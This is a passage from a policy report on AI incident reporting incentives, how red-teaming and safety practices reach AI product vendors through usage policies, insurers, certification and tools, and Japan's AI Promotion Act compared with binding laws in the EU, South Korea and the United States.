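SAFE offers no such protection. Regulators and affected parties would keep their legal rights, and TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out that a claimant's lawyers could demand the evidence a firm preserved for the exchange. Joining could therefore raise the cost of an incident above 10. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies want to share. Security firms already exchange information about attackers, but that is less embarrassing than reporting an incident involving their own products.

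Immunity might also give vendors less reason to report than it gives pilots. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, observed that air traffic controllers can see a violation without the pilot's help. Pilots who stay silent may be caught anyway, so immunity is worth having. Outsiders cannot see an AI company's failures in the same way, so a vendor risks little by not reporting a near miss that left no trace outside its own logs.

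Reciprocity works better once enough firms have joined. If a firm loses 10 by reporting, it breaks even when nine others report and gains when ten or more do. With fewer than nine, it is better off staying out, so an exchange might never start. Confidentiality makes starting much easier because it reduces the loss from reporting. If that loss is 2, a group of three is enough for every member to gain. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing arrangement of March 2025 began with six firms and a narrow agreement that protects trade secrets, which probably kept their losses low.

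An exchange that relies on reciprocity has trouble enforcing it, because it can't easily tell a firm that hides its incidents from one that has had none. It also has to keep outsiders from learning everything without reporting. Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public, as they are in aviation. That is better for small vendors and for everyone who uses AI, but it weakens the reason to join. If the public lessons were worth half as much as full reports, a firm that stayed silent while the other 19 reported would gain 9.5, slightly less than the 10 it would gain by reporting. The exchange could publish its lessons and still reward members by giving them the details earlier.

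A legal duty can make reporting the better choice even for a firm that expects no other firm to report. In this example, the expected penalty must exceed 9. If the authorities discover one hidden incident in five, a fine of 60 gives an expected penalty of 12. If they discover only one near miss in 100, the same expected penalty requires a fine of 1,200, which few legislatures would impose when no harm occurred. A duty also cannot ensure that reports are useful, since a frightened firm may write the least informative report its lawyers consider sufficient.

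These calculations support a duty to report serious incidents, combined with a protected voluntary channel for near misses. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* draws on incident databases in other sectors and similarly recommends a mixed system that includes mandatory reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine topics including mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and near misses. The Frontier Model Forum also wants voluntary channels for near misses, and warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in narrow duties, but the warning is consistent with the calculations above.

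Unlike in the example, firms and reports are not all equal. The example also leaves out the affected customer, whom vendors have the strongest reasons to tell. The bank will probably discover a wrong address when its own customer complains, and it can cancel the contract if the vendor kept quiet. A competitor that never hears about the hidden letter can't penalize the vendor for its silence. Without further rules, vendors will therefore probably report most reliably to large customers and least reliably to peers and the public.

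Smaller measures could also reduce the effort and risk of reporting. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a reporting form should require as little information as possible but let firms add more, and that firms should be able to reveal their identity only to the staff who receive the report. A specialised vendor would find it harder to stay anonymous, since competitors could easily guess who sells the only agent of its kind.

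Somebody also has to receive the reports. Accascina notes that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest and no power to punish. In Japan, J-AISI comes close, and it has already proposed an early-warning network. To fill NASA's role, it would still need a way to accept reports and a guarantee that they would not reach regulators or claimants' lawyers.

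## How safety practices reach vendors

A vendor might start red-teaming because a supplier or customer demands it, because a rival already does it, or because it has hired someone who learned the work elsewhere. These reasons match the three processes that DiMaggio and Powell used to explain why organisations in the same field become alike (*The iron cage revisited*, 1983, reprinted 2000). Coercive pressure comes from those a firm depends on, including the state. Mimetic change occurs when firms are unsure what works and imitate others. Normative change comes from professionals who share training and take it with them from job to job.

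DiMaggio and Powell linked these processes to dependence on a few suppliers, to unclear goals and poorly understood technology, and to the growth of professions. AI vendors fit the first two conditions well. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on models from three companies, and the members of J-AISI's task force complained that nobody knows how much testing is enough.

The theory predicts that vendors will come to resemble each other, not that they will become safer. According to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see students change out of colourful clothes into muted ones before job interviews. An interviewer could learn very little from the clothes about how well a student would do the job.

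### Usage policies of the frontier labs

Supplier terms are the most direct route, because a vendor that breaks them can lose access to the model its product runs on. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends input to Claude, including firms that reach it through a cloud provider and people who use products built on it. If a bank serves its customers through a Salesforce product built on Claude, the policy covers Salesforce, the bank and those customers. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

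The strictest duties apply to recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including credit, insurance, employment and medicine. Before such a recommendation reaches the individual or becomes a decision, "a qualified person must meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The firm must also tell the individual that AI helped produce the recommendation.

If the bank's agent blocks a lost card at the customer's request, it is probably just carrying out a person's decision, which Anthropic exempts. If it lowers her credit limit on its own judgement, a qualified employee has to review the change first. A recruitment chatbot that ranks applicants needs a reviewer too. But its vendor could comply without testing whether the rankings are fair, and a reviewer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice a bias that only shows up across thousands.

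Anthropic sets stricter requirements when Claude's output controls equipment that could injure someone and no human approves each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must go into a safe state if the connection fails, and limits on things like speed, force and temperature must work independently of the model. These requirements are good engineering practice, and they matter for industrial groups that connect models to their plants.

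OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas largely overlap with those in Anthropic's usage policy. Neither policy contains a general duty to red-team or evaluate a product before selling it.

A lab can change these duties for every customer at once. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* applied the high-risk requirements only to output that consumers see, exempting dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such general exemption, so a bank that uses Claude to decide on loans must meet the requirements even if only its own staff see the output.

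### Who checks compliance with the policies

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations, which trained staff then assess in context. Both labs' monitoring is aimed at misuse, so it can catch a customer who asks for help with a weapon. It is poorly suited to catching a bank that skips the human review, because that review happens after the output has left the lab. Anthropic probably sees even less with Agentforce, where Claude's traffic stays inside Salesforce's private cloud.

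According to OpenAI's changelog, until October 2022 developers had to wait for approval after submitting an application for review. OpenAI dropped the wait that month, and in November it also stopped requiring developers to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. It still reviews platforms that give other firms direct access to its models, but a vendor doesn't need this review just because its product uses an OpenAI model.

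The terms can also hinder testing. Anthropic forbids customers to bypass its guardrails through jailbreaks or prompt injection without prior authorisation. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", although it permits model evaluation and benchmarking. The labs have a reason for these rules, since any attacker could claim to be a tester. But a vendor that wants to use J-AISI's guide to red-team a lab's model should get permission first, and a cautious legal department might cancel the test rather than ask.

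Vendors often pass a supplier's terms on to their own customers as a document or a link. The data company Databricks hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from November 2025. That copy restricts the automation of high-stakes "decisions", while the current text restricts "actions", explicitly including transactions and submissions. A customer who relied on the old copy could miss the change that matters most for agents. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2025) is a single table that names Microsoft as the provider and links to its rules. It directs customers to their duties but doesn't explain how those duties apply to Optro's product.

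There is little direct evidence on whether suppliers' terms change what vendors do. One indirect test is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, which is easy to carry out and to check from outside. Microsoft's conduct rules for customers already included this duty in April 2025. Yet Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of that year, most of the 30 agents in their index did not disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI. That doesn't prove a breach, because the duty may not apply to every agent and customers can often add a notice themselves. Still, if supplier terms had much effect, one would expect disclosure by default to be more common.

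### Microsoft's testing conditions

Microsoft asks more of its customers than the two labs do. Version 2.0 of its *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct*, from April 2025, requires applications built on its AI services to be "tested thoroughly, continuously" and to have appropriate human oversight. Customers must also give users a way to report problems and must respond reasonably to the reports. Those who build autonomous systems must provide controls for monitoring them, spotting anomalies and intervening, especially before irreversible actions.

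These duties cover testing and a basic form of incident reporting, and they apply to the whole product. But Microsoft does not define "thoroughly", so the recruitment firm that sent 40 rude prompts to a model could probably conclude that it had complied. The code also doesn't require customers to submit their results. Microsoft decides whether a customer that breaks the code loses access.

The copyright terms are narrower but give customers a stronger incentive to comply. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against lawsuits over material its AI produced. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets conditions on this protection for customers who build on Azure OpenAI Service, or on other products whose safety settings they can change. They must instruct the model to avoid infringement and, for some uses, turn on particular filters. They must also evaluate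 their product "using tests designed to detect the output of third-party content", address any significant copying they find, and keep a report.

Microsoft asks for the report only if there is a claim, so nobody checks in advance. But a vendor that skipped the test could have to pay its own legal costs and damages, which gives it a good reason to do the work. Microsoft has required this since December 2023 and gives customers six months to meet most new conditions. The test also targets the right thing, because customers must evaluate what they built but don't have to test Microsoft's own services.

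The conditions cover only copying, not other harms such as an agent paying a forged invoice. A supplier could extend the same arrangement to those harms, for example by sharing the cost of a wrong payment if the vendor can produce a test report for the version of the agent that made it. The supplier would then want to know much more about the vendor's tests.

### What customers ask for

A customer has the most influence over a vendor just before signing a contract. KPMG Canada (2026) reports that business leaders, boards and regulators increasingly ask how a firm governs AI, who is accountable, and whether it can demonstrate appropriate controls. KPMG has an interest in describing this demand as strong, because it sells advice on these questions and was announcing its own AI certificate, but the trend is still believable. However, a vendor could answer all three questions well without knowing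 how often its product fails.

Certificates provide the better evidence that answers affect contracts. ISMS-AC (2026), the Japanese body that accredits certifiers of information management, lists meeting tender conditions among the benefits of ISO 27001, the information security certificate. *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介* (伏田, 2026) describes how NTT DATA obtained a certificate for AI management. 伏田, who heads technology governance there, expected the certificate to affect which services customers choose. It is much less clear whether any vendor has won or lost a contract over red-team results.

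Certificates are also far easier than test reports for a purchasing department to handle. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) runs a database, CertSearch, where buyers can verify a supplier's certificate, and offers a connection that puts the data directly into purchasing software (IAF, 2025). A clerk can check a certificate in seconds, but judging a test report requires an understanding of AI agents.

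Buyers could learn more from their questionnaires by asking how many complete tasks the vendor ran on the version for sale, how many failed and which faults remain. The recruitment firm from the earlier example would have no results to report, although both it and the careful invoice firm could truthfully answer yes to "Do you red-team your AI?" The contract could then give the buyer the right to repeat a sample of the tests, require notice before the vendor changes the model, and set how long the vendor keeps its logs.

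Large buyers have the bargaining power to get such clauses, and public bodies could publish theirs for smaller buyers to copy. A dental practice that buys an appointment agent online normally has to accept the vendor's standard terms. A vendor that sells only to customers of that size may never have to agree to such clauses.

### Insurers and the limit on a policy

An insurer can put pressure on a vendor by refusing to cover AI or by making cover depend on tests. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion gives the vendor a reason to test, because the vendor would have to pay for any harm itself, but the vendor has to guess which tests are worth doing.

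AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines an audit and technical tests with insurance. In principle this is better than a certificate alone, because an insurer loses money if the tests miss common faults. But the company has a commercial interest in both the standard and the insurance. The best evidence for the standard would be claims records showing that certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones, which will take years to collect.

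Even a well-informed insurer would undervalue tests for rare disasters, because a policy pays out only up to a limit. Suppose the invoice firm buys $5 million of cover, and its agent has two faults:

| | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage if it happens | $50,000 | $500 million |
| Expected damage per year | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Most the insurer would pay | $50,000 | $5 million |
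| Expected cost to the insurer per year | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The rare fault causes 100 times more expected damage but costs the insurer the same amount. So the insurer would offer at most a $5,000 discount for a test that removed either one. If the test for the common fault costs $2,000 and the test for the rare one costs $50,000, only the first makes financial sense to the insurer.

An uninsured vendor worth $3 million can't lose more than about $3 million, whatever damage its agent does. A larger firm has more to lose, so it is more likely to pay for expensive safety tests.

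### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

Vendors that don't know how much testing is enough are likely to copy whatever looks respectable. The labs do this too. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, OpenAI's 2025 rule on legal and medical advice mirrored one that Anthropic had announced two months earlier, although both companies may just have been worried about the same lawsuits. An international standard is the easiest model for vendors to copy.

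ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, has the same structure as ISO 27001 and includes an annex with 38 controls under ten objectives. The controls include defining how to verify that an AI system works and planning how to tell users about incidents. A certified vendor should therefore have some process for testing and for reporting incidents, but the standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for products.

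*AIMS適合性評価制度の概要* (郡司, 2026) describes three ways to assess whether a firm meets a standard. The firm can declare that it does, a customer can audit the firm, or an independent certifier can audit it. Only the independent certifier's assessment counts as certification. An accreditation body such as ISMS-AC checks the certifiers against another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in July 2025.

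NTT DATA obtained its certificate in November 2025. The company first compared its existing rules with the standard and wrote a manual to fill the gaps. It then put the manual into practice and used internal audits to check that it worked. Outside auditors reviewed the company in two stages. They first checked whether the rules and documents matched the standard, and NTT DATA responded to their comments with measures such as additional documents. They then examined whether the rules and documents were adequate and whether staff applied them adequately.

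The second stage is more valuable because it can expose a rule that nobody follows. But 伏田 does not mention the auditors attacking the product or measuring its errors, and the improvements he describes are to rules, roles and paperwork. Clearer roles can still make a product safer. For example, it helps a great deal if everyone knows who may switch off an agent that starts paying the wrong people.

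NTT DATA's certificate covers the development and provision of a single product, an assistant called LITRON. The company limited the scope so that the new system would match how people worked. This seems sensible, since a certificate for the whole group could easily have led to a manual that didn't match anyone's work. But a customer buying a different NTT DATA product has to read the scope before relying on the certificate. Genesys, which sells call-centre software, presents its certification to customers in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, and they should likewise ask which products it covers.

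### How far certificates spread in Japan

ISO 27001, the information security standard, gives an idea of how far a certificate can spread. In Japan, 144 organisations held a certificate under ISMS-AC's scheme at the end of its first fiscal year, 2002. The number passed 2,000 four years later and had reached 8,470 by the latest count, in 2026. Certification for AI management is just starting. ISMS-AC accredited its first two certifiers for AI management in January 2026, compared with 27 for information security. In March, 郡司 wrote that several organisations in Japan already held the AI certificate.

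The same history also gives reason to worry about quality. In December 2025, the users' group for information security management in Japan held a seminar on how to stop security management systems from turning into an empty form (形骸化), as ISMS-AC records in its annual report. According to JNSA (2026), the security association that helped to organise the seminar, one panel discussed how to close the gaps between managers and staff and between rules and reality. This doesn't show how common the problem is, but the people who run these systems still see a need to discuss it after more than 20 years of audits. AI management has the same type of audit, so it may develop the same problem.

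Jose Bishop, who runs the certification firm A Good Certification Group, told IT Brief Australia that businesses have long seen certification more as something they need to stay competitive than as a way to improve. Bishop was promoting his firm as the exception. NTT DATA said it wanted certification both to find gaps in its rules and to strengthen its brand.

A small vendor can get certified, but it has to write a manual, run internal audits and pass a two-stage review like NTT DATA's, with far fewer people to do the work. If the two engineers doing that work would otherwise be testing the payment tool, getting certified could make the product less safe for a few months.

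### Test tools and the people who use them

Free software that even a two-person company can download has made the technical part of testing much cheaper. Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on AI systems and helps score the replies. Garak, which Nvidia maintains, scans language models for known weaknesses. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a framework for building evaluations, including those of agents.

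Cloud providers also build tests into the services that vendors already use. By spring 2024 Microsoft had given its customers a guide to red-teaming, automated tests for harmful output, a filter against prompt injection, and monitoring for misuse.

These tools transfer the method well but don't include knowledge of the vendor's product. To find out whether a caller can talk a telecoms agent into a refund, the vendor has to write its own test, connect it to a safe copy of the billing system, and decide what counts as a failure.

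Larger companies have been buying the firms that make these testing tools. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose open-source software many developers use to test applications. These purchases could bring testing to vendors who would not have looked for it, by building it into products they already have. However, a vendor may also end up testing a supplier's model with that same supplier's tool. It can guard against this by running some tests with a tool from a different source.

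Consultants and auditors are the main professional route by which safety practices reach vendors. In 2023 Microsoft started a programme with PwC and EY to help its customers deploy AI responsibly, according to Technology Record's *Issue 30* (2023). KPMG Canada says getting certified has given it practical experience to share with clients. Accenture's staff could in principle use what they learn from evaluating Claude to help its other clients.

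People tend to pass on the habits of their own profession. ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme* explains that Japan's scheme for AI management includes bodies that certify individual auditors. In a February 2026 lecture, the association that certifies auditors introduced AI management by comparing it with information security. An auditor with an information security background knows how to find a missing control or an unsigned risk assessment, while a red-teamer is more used to trying to break the product. If vendors mostly hire such auditors, they will probably get good at documentation well before they get good at finding faults.

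Red-teamers who leave a frontier lab for a vendor bring their skills, but not the lab's safety framework or its power to delay a release. Unless the vendor gives them that power, even their good reports will have no effect.

### Small vendors and severe harm

The routes differ most in whether they reach small vendors and whether they spread tests for rare, severe harm or only for harm a customer would notice.

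| Route | Does it reach small vendors? | Which harms does it make them test for? |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' usage policies | Yes, all that rent the model | None in particular, though they ban dangerous uses and require controls on machines |
| Microsoft's code of conduct | Yes, all that build on its AI services | Any "undesirable behaviours", which the vendor has to define |
| Microsoft's copyright conditions | Yes, if they want the legal protection | Copying only |
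| Customers | Mostly those that sell to large organisations | Mainly failures that the customer would notice |
| Insurers | Those that buy cover for AI | Likely losses, up to the policy limit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A few, because of the work involved | Whatever the vendor's own risk assessment includes |
| Free test tools | Yes, if someone has the skill and time | Mostly known attacks on models |
| Consultants and new staff | Mostly those that can pay | Whatever these people learned to look for |

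The models that small vendors use come with considerable protection against rare, severe harm. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes regular evaluations for signs of catastrophic risk, and even a five-person start-up that builds on Claude benefits from any safeguards that result.

This doesn't help when the vendor's product causes the severe harm. Suppose a small vendor connects a model to the controls of a regional telecoms network, and one rare combination of alarms leads the agent to shut down emergency calls. The lab never tested that combination. The customer has seen the agent work perfectly for a year, an insurer would worry only about losses up to the policy limit, and an auditor would find the risk assessment in order. The vendor has to think of the test and pay for it itself, and none of the routes reliably makes it do so.

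The labs are in the best position to change this, because even the smallest vendor depends on them. Anthropic already requires a working stop control on dangerous machinery. It could also require vendors whose agents control essential services to test that control on the finished product, and ask to see the results before launch. OpenAI reviewed applications before launch until 2022, when it had far fewer customers. Reviewing every chatbot would be impractical now, but reviewing the small share of products that could cause a disaster might be manageable.

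## Japan's voluntary rules and the binding laws elsewhere

Japan has no law that would make a small vendor test its product when no supplier, customer or insurer requires it. Its national framework for AI consists of an act without fines, two sets of voluntary guidelines, and a testing institute that can only advise. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill with penalties, but it targets providers of the most capable AI and may change little for ordinary vendors.

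### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. Most of its 28 articles give the government tasks, such as supporting research and writing a national AI plan. Four provisions matter to a vendor, based on the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025).

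| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 7 | Firms that develop, provide or use AI products "must cooperate" with government measures |
| Article 13 | The government issues guidelines that follow international norms |
| Article 16 | The government collects information, analyses cases in which improper use of AI infringed people's rights, and gives firms guidance and advice or takes "other necessary measures" |
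| Article 25(2) | The AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the cabinet, may ask anyone for cooperation if it is particularly necessary |

The Act does not require firms to test products or report incidents, and it contains no penalties. A vendor that breaks the duty to cooperate will probably receive only further advice.

The government gave its reasons in a one-page summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*. It said that Japan lags in developing and using AI, that many of its citizens are worried about the technology, and that the government wants Japan to be the friendliest country for developing and using it. The draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 put development first. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, 455.9 billion of the 502.7 billion yen was for strengthening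 Japan's ability to develop AI, and 1.1 billion was for AI governance.

The ministries behind Japan's business guidelines add that laws take effect too slowly to keep up with AI and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. The point about speed is good, because a law that had fixed J-AISI's 2024 list of things to evaluate would have missed most of what can go wrong with agents. But a law could require vendors to test their products and show customers the results, and leave the choice of tests to guidelines that officials can update every year.

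### What the guidelines ask of vendors

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), adopted on 19 December 2025, is the guidance that Article 13 calls for. It lists ten elements that firms should consider, including safety, fairness and transparency, but deliberately sets no single standard of appropriate AI. Each firm is supposed to respond in a way that suits its size and position and the risks. Red-teaming appears only in a footnote, which describes a mix of internal and independent external tests as "desirable". The guideline doesn't mention incident reporting. Its most concrete request to a vendor is a plan for keeping its service running if the system fails.

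The headquarters also suggests that firms manage their risks through ISO/IEC 42001 or the Hiroshima reporting framework, an OECD-run questionnaire about AI risk. It expects firms that publicly explain this work to gain a competitive advantage. So the government is relying largely on customer pressure, which tends to produce certificates more readily than test results.

A second voluntary document, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2*, goes into more detail. Japan's communications and economy ministries published it on 31 March 2026. Like J-AISI, the ministries divide firms into developers, providers and business users, or roughly labs, vendors and deployers.

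| Role | Testing and checking | Information and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Study in advance what harm the AI could do, check for unfair bias, keep records that allow later checks | Tell providers about foreseeable risks, the intended scope of use, and the causes of failures |
| Provider | Make sure the product works properly under expected conditions, examine how customers' conditions differ from those the developer expected, evaluate outputs regularly for bias | Tell customers about failures and incidents, and share information about incidents "within reasonable extent" |
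| Business user | Follow the provider's instructions, confirm that the system works as specified, check outputs before using them | Tell people if AI helps to evaluate them, and set up a help desk where reasonable |

The provider's tasks are well chosen. Examining how a customer's conditions differ from the developer's expectations could reveal many of the faults that a lab's tests of Claude would miss. However, the chapter for providers doesn't mention red-teaming, although the chapter for developers does, in an international code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. Providers that want to share information about an incident also have no deadline and aren't told where to send it.

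Version 1.2 added material on AI agents. According to the Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), the ministries now advise companies to build human judgement into agents and give them only the permissions they need. The ministries also clarified that a company that fine-tunes a model and sells a product built on it is both a developer and a provider. This is sensible, because a vendor that has altered a model can't leave the developer's tasks to the lab that trained the original.

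The guidelines may have some indirect legal force. Inoue and Kamata (2025), in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, expect that they could influence courts and government purchasing. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) advises that following the December guideline would count in directors' favour if an AI incident led someone to question whether they had done their duty. That gives the board of a large company a reason to care about the guideline, but it probably matters much less to a start-up whose directors are also its engineers.

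### J-AISI's role and limits

J-AISI produces guides and test tools and helps run the study group that updates the business guidelines. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-backed body, and works with the Cabinet Office, 12 other ministries and agencies, and five partner organisations. It has no power to inspect a product or demand a test report.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had about 30 staff, including part-timers, in March 2026. It puts the British institute's staff at about 200 and the American institute's at about 60. Japan's first AI plan, from December 2025, called for J-AISI to double in size immediately. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) has since published a revised plan, dated 14 July. J-AISI says that limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to hire AI specialists, and that several layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

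More staff would help J-AISI handle requests from its task force of AI companies, such as tests for finance and medicine. But even with 60 people, it would depend on vendors volunteering, and the vendors most willing to show their products to a public institute are unlikely to be those with the worst faults.

### What the government can do to an unwilling firm

Suppose the recruitment firm from the earlier example ignores all this guidance, and its chatbot ranks women below equally qualified men. Under Article 16, the government could investigate and advise the firm to change the product, but the firm could refuse.

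It is less clear whether the government could punish the firm by naming it. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, describes public disclosure as an option, but the Act does not explicitly give the government power to name firms. It mentions only providing information and "other necessary measures", which lawyers at Clifford Chance consider poorly defined. Oh-Ebashi (2025) reports that policy discussions raised the idea of naming uncooperative firms but that no formal mechanism exists. A minister can still name a company at a press conference.

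Older laws are stronger, and they apply to AI as they do to everything else:

- **Privacy.** Japan's personal information law limits what firms may do with customers' data. Since 2022 it has also required them to report some leaks to the privacy regulator, including those affecting more than 1,000 people.
- **Consumer protection.** A bank could be liable if its agent misleads customers about a fee and nobody at the bank had checked the information.
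- **Copyright.** If a model's output closely resembles a work in its training data, Inoue and Kamata explain, the developer has to prove that the model didn't copy it. A court can ban further use and, in extreme cases, order the destruction of the model.
- **Finance.** The financial regulator can order a bank to improve its controls, including how it supervises contractors.
- **Product liability.** The law covers physical goods, so it can apply to a robot that contains AI but generally not to software sold on its own.

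The duty to report leaks is the closest thing Japan has to compulsory incident reporting for an ordinary vendor. It would cover an agent that exposed thousands of account balances, but not one that quoted the wrong mortgage rate to as many people. Most of these laws also apply only after something has gone wrong, and many apply first to the bank. In those cases, the vendor is affected only if the bank complains or its contract with the bank makes the vendor pay.

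### Grok and the firms that would not cooperate

The clearest public test of the Act's softer powers came in January 2026. People on Elon Musk's social network X were using its AI service, Grok, to make fake sexual images of real people, and the Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements. On 16 January the minister in charge, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not responded and that the government would consider all options, including legal ones, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Bernama, Malaysia's news agency, reported that formal guidance under the AI law could follow if nothing improved.

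The government began with an informal request, and the next step it was considering, formal guidance, was also only advice. Onoda named the company publicly, which required no special power. It is unclear whether the government ever issued the guidance. The case is also weak evidence of how Japan would treat an enterprise vendor, because Grok was a consumer product with victims worldwide and several other governments were already investigating. A recruitment chatbot with a hidden bias would be much less likely to come to a minister's attention.

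Other authorities have also been cautious. The privacy regulator warned OpenAI in June 2023 about its handling of personal data, but by July 2025 it had issued no further public warning to an AI company, according to Inoue and Kamata. Asia News Network's *Japan Fair Trade Commission to launch investigation into use of news articles* (December 2025) reported that the competition authority was planning a fact-finding investigation of AI search engines, including Google's and Microsoft's.

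The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* raises the main criticism of Japan's approach, which is that firms can interpret vague principles to suit themselves or ignore them altogether. A guideline that sets no standard leads almost directly to self-serving interpretations, since even the recruitment firm could describe its testing as appropriate to its size.

There is now some official evidence of the second problem. In November 2026, a government working group disclosed that some firms had refused to cooperate with a survey under Article 16, according to the news site 日本時事新聞. The group didn't identify the firms or the survey, so the firms may not have been enterprise vendors, and the refusals may have been rare. Still, these firms refused a direct government request, which is harder to ignore than a footnote about red-teaming.

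### The November 2026 bill

The working group first met on 28 October 2026 to review the AI Act and related law. Some members thought that Article 16 was only partly effective and that it might be time to make certain disclosures compulsory, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). They also questioned whether Article 16 lets the government request a report when harm is likely but hasn't happened yet. If it doesn't, the government can't use it to learn about near misses.

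On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take safety measures and report serious accidents, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government plans to finalise the bill soon and send it to parliament. The working group's earlier outline also gave the government the power to demand reports and issue orders, and gave J-AISI a larger role. A provider would face a penalty for defying a demand or an order, but not for the unsafe conduct itself. The group had not yet set the size of the penalties or the level of performance at which the duties would begin.

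The agent incidents of 2026 probably influenced this change, but they were not its only cause. The working group cited fears of cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism as well as unexpected AI behaviour. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, presents the bill as a response to threats such as AI escaping control, while Jiji Press emphasises cyberattacks. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Google asked the group to avoid duties that apply before release.

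The bill would probably change little about how ordinary vendors test their products. The working group wanted binding rules only for a few severe risks from high-performance AI, with existing laws and guidelines covering everything else. If a firm builds another company's model into its product, the group considered it reasonable for the company supplying the model to handle safety. It advised caution about giving both firms the same duties, and was also considering exempting specialised services with little risk.

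This makes sense for the harms the bill is meant to prevent, which the labs are best placed to test for. But it doesn't cover faults in what a vendor adds, such as a payment tool, and the outline includes no separate, lighter duty for the firm that connects such a tool. Vendors that train their own models won't know whether the bill covers them until the performance threshold is set.

Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) reports that a different government panel has begun discussing who should be liable for harm caused by AI. This panel may matter more to vendors. If they had to pay for more of the damage their agents cause, many would have a financial reason to test those agents, which no guideline provides. Meanwhile, News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* describes talks on relaxing rules that hinder the use of AI, with recommendations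 due around May 2027.

### Binding laws in the EU, South Korea and the United States

Other governments have passed binding AI laws, but few of these laws would make an ordinary vendor test its product or report an incident.

| Law | Must an ordinary vendor test? | Must it report incidents? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only a high-risk product | Only serious incidents involving a high-risk product | In force in stages, with high-risk duties due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
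| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not explicitly, but a high-impact product needs a risk management plan | No general duty | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act reaches furthest, because many of its duties depend on what a product is for rather than how powerful the model is. The high-risk uses include ranking job applicants and judging whether a person should get credit. A firm that sells such a product is responsible for it even if another company trained the model. The firm must test the product before selling it, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and must keep monitoring it afterwards.

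The recruitment firm would therefore have to test how its chatbot ranks people against a pass mark set in advance. It could usually assess its own compliance without an outside inspector. The invoice firm, whose agent can lose far more money, would probably have no such duty, since paying invoices isn't on the high-risk list. A bank's lost-card agent wouldn't be on the list either, but the bank's customers must be told they are dealing with AI.

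A seller of a high-risk product must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death or a major disruption of essential infrastructure. Serious incidents include grave harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the recruitment chatbot could qualify, but a near miss would not.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. The reporting duty depends on the same high-risk classification, so it effectively starts at the same time. The vendors that the Act covers have at least another year before anyone can fine them for not testing. The EU's separate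 duties for the most capable general-purpose models already apply, but they are aimed mainly at models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, which few vendors come near.

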